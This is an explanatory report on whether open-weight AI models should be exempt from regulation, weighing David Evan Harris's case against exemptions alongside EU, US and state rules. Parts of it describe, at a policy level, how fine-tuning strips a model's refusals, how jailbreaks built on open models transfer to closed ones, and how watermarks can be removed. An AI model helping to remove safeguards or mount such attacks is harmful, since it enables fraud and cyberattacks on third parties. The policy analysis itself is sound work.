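# Should open-source AI models be exempt from regulation? The argument that unsecured models are the greater threat

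## Open-source, open-weight and "unsecured" models

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that their developers control, and the public can use them only through an app or a paid API. Governments writing rules for AI have had to decide whether open-weight models should carry the same duties as closed ones or fewer. Advocates of an exemption argue that openness helps research and competition. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023) that open-weight models, which Harris calls "unsecured", are more dangerous than closed ones and should get no exemption.

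### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. The weights are set during training rather than written by engineers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes training as feeding the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for good answers, penalise bad ones and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

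Training a model produces a file. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the file for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, holds 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone who copies it has the result of the whole training run for the price of a hard drive.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a law firm on its own contracts. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that the less demanding methods take a few hours on one high-end graphics chip, although the largest models require far more equipment and skill. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests, which is why it comes up in nearly every dispute about open weights.

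### Using a service and running a model oneself

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Such systems often include filters that check inputs and outputs, and a company that runs one can also keep logs and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the company's filters, logs or account bans. Any refusals trained into the weights remain unless someone removes them.

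The developer of a closed model can therefore watch how people use it, fix a weakness for everyone at once, and withdraw the product. On 12 June 2026 a US export order obliged Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Because the company could not tell users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, Americans included, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press. A firm running an open-weight model on its own servers cannot be cut off in this way. But nobody can switch off a fraudster's copy either, and the developer will probably never learn that it exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release. The document has some weight as an admission because one of the two organisations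 behind it, Z.AI, is a leading Chinese publisher of open weights.

Users of open-weight models do not always run the models themselves. Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer and needs a server with many graphics chips, as Digital Trends noted in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Most people who use K3 will reach it through a company's service, and Willison counted seven providers offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared. These hosts can, if they choose, filter and monitor use much as a closed developer can. But some small models now fit on a phone, where there is no provider to filter or monitor their use.

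### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of openness, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models published with everything used to make them. Four levels are enough to follow the argument about exemptions.

| Step | What outsiders get | A current example |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers from a model on the developer's servers, and sometimes fine-tuning there | Claude Fable (Anthropic) |
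| Gated download | The weights, once the user has identified themselves and accepted terms | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Public weights | The weights, for anyone with an internet connection | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights with code and data | The weights, plus what a researcher needs to retrace the training | K2 Horizon (IFM, Abu Dhabi) |

The gated step is the least stable of the four. To download Llama 4 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, people must accept Meta's licence and give their contact details. This records who they are more than it screens them, and Bengio and colleagues simply class Llama 4 as open-weight. A stricter gate might admit only vetted researchers, but it would stop working once one of them uploaded a copy elsewhere.

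K2 Horizon, which is unrelated to Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, is at the most open end of the range. The research institute IFM released the six-model family on 3 September 2026 with training data, code and snapshots saved partway through training, so that others could reproduce the results, as CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported. The smallest model is for devices such as smartwatches. Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are similarly open.

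A developer can move a model through these stages towards open release, but cannot reverse the process. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026, then made it a public download eleven days later. It could have stopped at the first stage. Now it can release a better version or ask hosts to delete the old one, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

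Risk also does not rise evenly with each step. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and has little use for the training data, so most of the added risk comes when the weights are released. Most of the added transparency comes later, with the data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out access to weights as the focus for governance, for much this reason. An exemption justified by transparency fits this pattern poorly, because a developer who releases only the weights creates nearly all of the risk but provides only part of the benefit.

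### What "open source" requires

The term "open source" comes from software. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman began a project to write programs that anyone could run, study, change and pass on, and in 1989 the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, turned those freedoms into legal terms. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* traces the history from there through Linux to today's AI companies. Developers of open-source software publish the source code, which is the text that programmers write and edit. A neural network has no such text, so it is less obvious what its developer must publish for it to count as open source.

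The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition for software, offered an answer for AI in 2024. Under its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer has to supply three things to make those freedoms real:

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
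- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item was the contested one, because it does not require developers to release all their training data, and some people think a model should be called open source only if they do. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the compromise with an example from medicine. A hospital may lawfully train a model on patient records that it is not allowed to share, so a stricter rule would make open source impossible in such fields. Developers must still publish the data they can lawfully share and describe the rest.

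Even the looser test excludes most of what the press calls open source. When volunteers tried out the definition, OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. K2 Horizon appeared a few weeks after that count. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved for software, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not make them open-source AI.

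BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience project, shows that the strict definition of open source does not measure safety. Its makers published weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts how people may use it. The Open Source Initiative thinks BLOOM would probably qualify if the legal terms changed. The definition requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids certain uses does not qualify. The Initiative treats responsible release as a separate issue. That is a reasonable position for a standards body, but a law that eased the rules for "open-source AI" in the strict sense would sort models by transparency and user freedom, regardless of how dangerous they are.

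### Who the licence binds

A model's licence can determine whether a lawful business can use it at all. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, with two conditions for larger firms. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff without a separate agreement. Most cloud providers would have to negotiate one. The blog Interconnected called the revenue threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot correctly describes K3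 as open-weight rather than open source.

It is less clear whether courts would enforce such terms. Licences usually rely on copyright, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether model weights can be copyrighted. Companies with legal departments and reputations to protect tend to comply anyway.

A criminal has neither worry. The K3 licence already requires users to obey the law, so a fraudster who uses the model to write scam messages is committing a crime as well as breaching the licence. Harris calls open-source licences "meaningless" against the actors who matter most, including hostile states and organised scammers. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. Hosts such as Hugging Face can have some effect by taking down variants built for abuse. Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant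 barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones, who will find another copy.

### The word "unsecured"

Harris chose the word "unsecured" partly for lack of a better one. A US executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", which Harris found accurate but too hard to say. Harris rejected "open source" because it refers to licences that bad actors ignore and because nobody had yet agreed on what it meant for AI. "Unsecured" was short, and Harris intended it to mean both that the developer has chosen not to secure the weights and that the resulting systems threaten security.

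The double meaning of "unsecured" is also the problem with the term. It describes a simple fact, that the developer doesn't guard the model's weights, but it also implies that the model is a threat, which requires evidence about what the model can do, who would misuse it and what they could do without it. A reader who accepts the label because the weights are unguarded also accepts the threat without hearing an argument for it. Harris's own article concedes that "not all unsecured models pose a threat" and supports thresholds below which lighter rules would apply. A model small enough to run on a smartwatch may be unsecured in the literal sense and still be harmless.

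The word "secured", in turn, overstates the safety of closed models, which are also vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Harris acknowledges this but adds that developers can fix such weaknesses as people find them. The weights of closed models may not be very secure either. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

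In Harris's defence, "open" is also a loaded word. It carries decades of goodwill from free software, and companies that publish weights under restrictive terms have been happy to benefit from it. "Open-weight" is duller but better, since it describes what the developer did with the weights without implying how dangerous the model is.

### How the question arose, and why it came back

Legislators first faced the problem in 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, drafts of the EU AI Act acquired passages that would exempt open-source models from some duties, and President Biden's executive order opened a public consultation on models with "widely available" weights, noting both their benefits and the ease of removing their safeguards. Harris wrote that December with both Brussels and Washington in mind. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek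 published R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The matter became urgent again in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American closed models on popular tests, though not in cyber skills or mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). By September, the strongest open models were overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and on restricted Nvidia chips. An industry letter of 24 July urged Washington not to impose sweeping limits on downloadable models, and Digital Trends reported that its signatories doubled within a day to 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google. Amazon and Anthropic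 did not sign. In August, the Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) warned members of possible trade block-lists and executive orders against open weights. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", in the words of Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian.

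## What existing laws exempt

Legislators can exempt open models in four ways, which are often conflated in the debate over whether they should. They can leave open models out of a law altogether. They can waive particular duties, usually paperwork that seems pointless for a model anyone can inspect. They can set a threshold of size or capability and exempt every model below it, open or closed. Or they can exempt people who give software away outside any business, so that volunteers don't have the same obligations as manufacturers. Harris supports a size threshold but objects to exemptions based on openness.

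### Open-source systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems (finished products, such as chatbots or tools for screening job applicants) and for the general-purpose models inside them. Each set of rules has its own open-source exemption.

Article 2(12) deals with systems. In the current wording, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, the Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are:

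- high-risk systems, for example in employment, education or migration;
- systems covered by Article 5, which bans certain practices outright;
- systems covered by Article 50, which imposes transparency duties such as marking AI-generated content.

This exemption makes little difference, though it appears to cover the whole Act. A closed system outside those categories also has almost no duties under the Act, so an open-source spam filter and its closed competitor are in nearly the same legal position. The main duty, in Article 4, is for companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened it.

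The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until those dates, the high-risk exception to Article 2(12) has little practical effect.

### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The exemption for general-purpose models is more substantial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* classifies a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

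A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market ordinarily has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. A company based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source developers from keeping the documentation, informing other firms and appointing a representative, but these developers still need a copyright policy and must publish the training summary.

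In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the waiver. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent. The copyright and training-data duties still apply because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data.

The transparency argument is only partly convincing. The documentation that the Act waives includes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Anyone with the weights can run new tests, but the weights don't contain the earlier results. Another drawback is that a Chinese developer who qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to appoint a representative for European regulators to contact, and the strongest open models are mostly Chinese.

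All of this falls away for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it once training passes 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can hear arguments against the presumption and can also designate models itself. The guidelines estimate the total by multiplying four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each can do per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer does not have to count the computation that trained a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new one learned from, which matters because the threshold is meant to track capability.

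Above the threshold, an open-source developer has all the obligations of a closed one, including notifying the Commission, taking measures for the model's safety and security, and reporting serious incidents. The EU's position is therefore fairly close to the one Harris took in 2023. It exempts open models from some paperwork but withdraws the exemption from the models it considers most dangerous.

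### Which licences qualify, and what counts as making money

The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, not just published weights. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get an extra licence once monthly users exceed a set number, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence, which requires a separate agreement for larger resellers, appears to fail this test. If so, Moonshot would have to provide the full documentation for K3 whether or not its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

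In other respects the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does. A developer must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations, for others to build with it, but can keep the training code private. The guidelines also let a licence forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. This seems to conflict with an earlier paragraph of the guidelines, which allows almost no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms. If the safety passage prevails, BLOOM, whose use restrictions keep it from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, might still qualify under the Act.

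The developer must not charge for the model either. The Commission interprets charging broadly to include offering a licence that is free for academics but not for businesses, requiring users to buy support to get access, and making the model available only on the developer's own paid or ad-funded site. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the data is used only for security.

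That last rule affects gated downloads such as Llama 4's. The guidelines allow identity checks for safety if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But a developer who also uses people's contact details for marketing would lose the exemption.

A company can offer purely optional paid services and remain exempt. For example, it can give away a model under a free licence and sell a premium version with extra features.

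### People who modify someone else's model

Fine-tuning an open model rarely brings duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

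Small fine-tuning jobs fall far below the one-third threshold. Ten hours on one of the chips in the example above, again at 40% of peak, is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. A person could train away a model's refusals and still be far below it. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still argue that such a change significantly raised the systemic risk, but in its guidelines it expects few modifiers to qualify for now.

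### What changed in the EU in 2026

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 2(12) or the exemptions for general-purpose models, but it added to the practices banned under Article 5. The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also apply to open-source systems, because the open-source exemption does not extend to Article 5. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

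A developer breaks the new rules by releasing a system intended for such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". In the preamble, which mentions open-source releases, the European Union says that the steps a developer must take after people get around the safeguards should be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. The ban therefore covers open developers, with some allowance for their inability to change copies that other people hold. The text doesn't specify whether a few hours of fine-tuning is a "significant" modification. The ban also applies to systems, not models, so it may be harder to apply to a file of weights alone than to an image generator that is ready to run.

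The Omnibus also adjusted a smaller exemption. The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the model is open. It is unclear how a developer would sign agreements with everyone who has downloaded its weights.

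Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The White House testing programme

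The United States exempts open models more broadly than the European Union does, although the US review is voluntary. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies in a closed meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills would go to the government for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

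The review is voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. Anthropic had already been forced to withdraw models in June under an export order.

Reports differ on whose open models the framework exempts. The Journal described an exemption for models "made by U.S. companies", as did Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The Straits Times reported in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that officials told the companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested either. These reports are consistent if the programme covers only closed American models, as the Journal's sources said, because every open-weight model would then fall outside it, regardless of origin.

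Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, added that open-weight models might still face review if they later made a breakthrough in capability. That would make the exemption provisional. Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills when it came out, so a test aimed at state-of-the-art hacking ability might not have covered the open models of August 2026 even without an exemption. The exemption only makes a difference when an open model catches up, and according to Xinhua's report, that is when the government might reconsider it.

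All these accounts come from unnamed sources, and the public cannot check them against the framework's text, which the White House had no plans to publish. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the administration for showing the rules to a few companies but not to the public.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the light approach by saying that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its process. That objection applies to binding rules for any model, so it doesn't explain why a government worried about hacking would test a closed model and skip an open one with the same skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory reviews of both.

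### California and New York

Neither of the main state laws on frontier models contains an exemption for open weights. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both impose duties when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, so those duties apply to open developers only if uploading weights counts as deployment.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same words. People who download a model's weights can do everything on that list, while a customer of a paid service can use the model but can't copy it, so the definition fits an open release better than it fits ChatGPT. Both laws exclude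 access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. That would exempt a preview for vetted testers but is unlikely to exempt a public download.

These two state laws do exempt smaller models, and they exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about ten months to reach that. An open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's full set of duties but none under the state laws.

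Any developer above the threshold must report serious safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish a short report giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. New York's penalties apply to these large companies and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

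The revenue test may help some open developers, since giving away weights earns nothing directly. A start-up could release an open frontier model and have to file only the short report and the incident reports. Meta would have to do more, because the laws count the revenue of the whole corporate group. New York separately exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium.

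Some provisions fit closed models better, though. The plan must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so this requirement no longer applies to weights once they are public. Developers must also report unauthorised access to or modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but everyone is authorised to access an open model's weights. A developer would still have to report catastrophic harm from an open model if it learned of it.

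Both laws also exclude some information from the definition of catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source other than an AI model. A developer can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's open model already provides the same dangerous information.

People who work with models they didn't develop are mostly exempt from these duties. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that firms which only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. Someone who fine-tunes an open frontier model probably isn't one either, because the statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power that developer used or intends to use. As in the EU, removing a model's refusals doesn't make someone its developer.

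California's legislature acknowledged that the threshold in SB 53 might prove too high. In the bill's findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must take input from the open-source community.

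### Free software in EU product law

Two other EU laws follow the fourth approach, in which the exemption depends on whether a release is commercial. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

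The Cyber Resilience Act has a middle category that the Directive lacks, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face the Act's fines. Under the Directive, a supplier is either liable or not. If a volunteer's free component ends up in a commercial product and causes harm, the manufacturer can be liable, but the volunteer is not.

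"Commercial" in the product laws means something different from "monetised" in the AI Act. The AI Act guidelines let a company sell optional services around a free model and keep its exemption, but under the Cyber Resilience Act, releasing free software to make money from other services can be a commercial activity. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid platform might therefore be exempt from paperwork under the AI Act and still count as a commercial supplier under the product laws.

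Neither product law was written with model weights in mind. The Cyber Resilience Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, which weights lack, so courts and regulators will have to decide how far the exemption applies to them. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules in certain conditions.

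The table sets out each exemption and its limits.

| Law or programme | What is exempt | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(12) | Open-source AI systems, from the whole Act | High-risk use, a banned practice, or a transparency duty under Article 50 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | Open-source general-purpose models, from technical documentation, information for other firms and an EU representative | Systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations), a restrictive licence, charging for the model, or withholding the required information |
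| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Free and open-source software outside commercial activity; lighter duties for stewards | Commercial supply |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Free and open-source software outside commercial activity | Commercial supply |
| White House testing framework (unpublished) | Reportedly all open-weight models, from voluntary testing | Possibly a breakthrough in capability |
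| California SB 53 | Nothing for openness; models at or below 10²⁶ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million adds duties |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus academic research at New York colleges and Empire AI | As in California; for colleges, work beyond academic research |

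## The argument that unsecured models are the greater threat

Harris argues against exemptions by listing nine reasons why open-weight models are "the best choice for bad actors" in almost all cases. Harris restated the argument more cautiously in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), a paper written with Anamitra Deb of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Harris and Deb concede that people misuse closed models too and that spies could steal their weights. They claim only that offering a model as a closed service, rather than as a download, gives its developer chances to stop abuse on a large scale.

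### Nine reasons, four premises

Harris's nine reasons overlap. The table sorts them under the claims they support.

| Premise | Harris's reasons |
|---|---|
| People can remove the safeguards | They can strip out safety features, fine-tune the model to be better at abuse, and get past its barriers to designing dangerous materials |
| Nobody can monitor or limit use | There is no monitoring for misuse or bias and no cap on output; people can profile targets from bulk data, strip watermarks automatically, and work out attacks on closed models |
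| Nobody can recall a release | The developer cannot patch copies that others hold |
| Bad actors therefore prefer open models | Harris infers this from the rest |

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to what it could already do, whereas fine-tuning it for abuse can add new capabilities. Harris's example of such fine-tuning is GPT-4chan, which its creator trained to produce hate speech in the style of the forum 4chan. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning service, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the problem as far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

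A closed model can also pick out likely scam victims from a stolen database or reword text to remove a watermark (a hidden mark showing that AI produced it). Both uses are examples of a broader argument about limits, which is that a closed model's developer can cap how much any one account produces, while people running a model on their own machines are limited only by their hardware.

Researchers have used open models to develop jailbreaks, some of which also work on closed models. Open models may therefore be responsible for part of the danger from closed ones, and a simple comparison of the two would leave this out.

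The least controversial claim is that released weights cannot be recalled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

The claim about what bad actors prefer is weaker, because it is a prediction about behaviour. It assumes that they care more about refusals and detection than about quality, convenience and the cost of hardware. Harris and Deb's own example complicates the claim. Microsoft and OpenAI caught hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using their systems to improve cyberattacks, even though those hackers could have downloaded an open model. Harris and Deb reply that the hackers could easily switch to one and would probably never be caught. That is plausible, but it also means cases like this can't show which kind of model bad actors prefer, since only the closed services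 can catch them.

### Two premises Harris leaves unstated

Even if all four claims are true, it doesn't follow that open models should get no exemption. The argument needs two more premises:

- no equally useful tool is already available to the people who would misuse the model;
- rules should be no weaker where the threat is greater.

Without the first of these, a release may add no threat. Suppose a fraudster can already download five models that write flawless scam emails, and a developer publishes a sixth. Even if the fraudster likes the sixth best and can remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor or recall it, the victims are no worse off. Researchers at Stanford call the difference a release makes its "marginal risk", and they tried to assess it for open models in a *Science* paper that Tech Brew (2024) covered.

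Harris comes closest to defending this premise by pointing out that very few groups could train such a model. But a fraudster who can't train one may still be able to use an older open model, a search engine or a jailbroken chatbot. The premise is easier to defend for an exemption than for a single release. Each new model may add little to the one before, but an exemption covers all of them, so it should be compared with a world in which developers had released fewer or none.

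The premise that more dangerous models should face stricter rules is also open to dispute. A legislator could agree that open models are more dangerous and still give them lighter duties, because danger is only one consideration. Regulators accept harsher side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill because the cancer drug does more good. A duty may also do nothing to reduce the danger in question. If the EU required open developers to write documentation for the firms that build on their models, that would not stop scammers from using them.

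A narrower version of the argument is more convincing, namely that rules aimed at a particular danger should be no weaker where that danger is greater. This is a reason to oppose the reported US policy of testing closed models, but not open ones, for hacking skills. It gives little reason to oppose the EU's waiver for technical documentation.

Harris claims that unsecured models are the greater threat, which is more than the argument needs. Harris mostly wants the same rules for open and closed models, and an equal threat would be enough to justify those. After looking for rules specific to open models, Harris concluded that nearly all the good ones made sense for closed models too, though closed developers would find them much easier to follow.

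### Two meanings of "greater threat"

"Unsecured models are the greater threat" could mean that any given model is more dangerous open than closed, or that open models as a class do more harm than closed ones. Harris's list mostly supports the first claim, but the description of open models as a "massive series of threats" suggests the second.

The claim can be tested for a given model by supposing that a company offers it as a service on Monday and publishes its weights on Tuesday. The service stays up, so people who want to misuse the model lose nothing. Those with enough hardware can now also run it without filters, logs or caps, and fine-tune it however they like, so the opportunities for misuse can only grow. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in almost exactly this way.

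Harris's point is sound, but the thought experiment shows only which model is more dangerous, not by how much. If the model is harmless, there is no difference. If it is too big for most people to run, the extra danger comes mainly from those who can afford a server. The difference also shrinks if the safeguards were already poor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested K3 together, and The Decoder reported that the model helped with offensive cyber operations "without pushback". Publishing such a model removes few refusals, so the developer mostly gives up the ability to monitor users and cut them off.

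More opportunity for misuse doesn't always lead to more harm overall, because defenders get the weights too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years and have become a standard part of cyberdefence.

As a claim about classes, Harris's "almost all cases" is too strong, because it fits only the tasks that open models already do well. Suppose a criminal can choose between a weak open model with no refusals and a far stronger closed model with decent safeguards. Both can write a scam email, so the criminal would do better with the open one, which leaves no record with a developer. But if the criminal wants to break into a browser in a way that only the closed model can work out, the open model is no use,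 and the best option is to trick the closed one. That could well work, since in tests described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

K3 is a real example of the weaker open model. The two institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The test measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%, but above the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

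Such gaps don't last. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. An open model may therefore be able to do a hacking task in about half a year that only closed models can do today, so the comparison between open and closed models changes over time.

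An exemption treats two equally capable models differently because one is open, so the debate about exemptions depends on whether openness makes a given model more dangerous. It usually does, if the model is capable enough to be worth misusing. Harris doesn't need to show that open models as a class are more dangerous than closed ones, so critics don't refute his argument by replying that the most powerful models are closed.

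### What Harris would exempt

Despite the "No Exemptions" in the article's title, Harris does not want to restrict every open model. Harris would set lighter rules below a threshold and allow the release of models whose developers can demonstrate that nobody could repurpose them for harm. Harris also accepts that openness can keep any single company from controlling access to AI, has long taken part in the open-source movement, and founded a project that gave the Internet Archive almost 500 hours of freely licensed video.

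How much this concedes depends on the threshold. Harris suggests treating a model as higher-risk if it meets any one of these tests:

- it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences;
- it cost more than $100,000 to train;
- it has more than 10 billion parameters;
- it scores higher than current models on standard tests of capability or risk;
- it can produce highly realistic images, audio or video.

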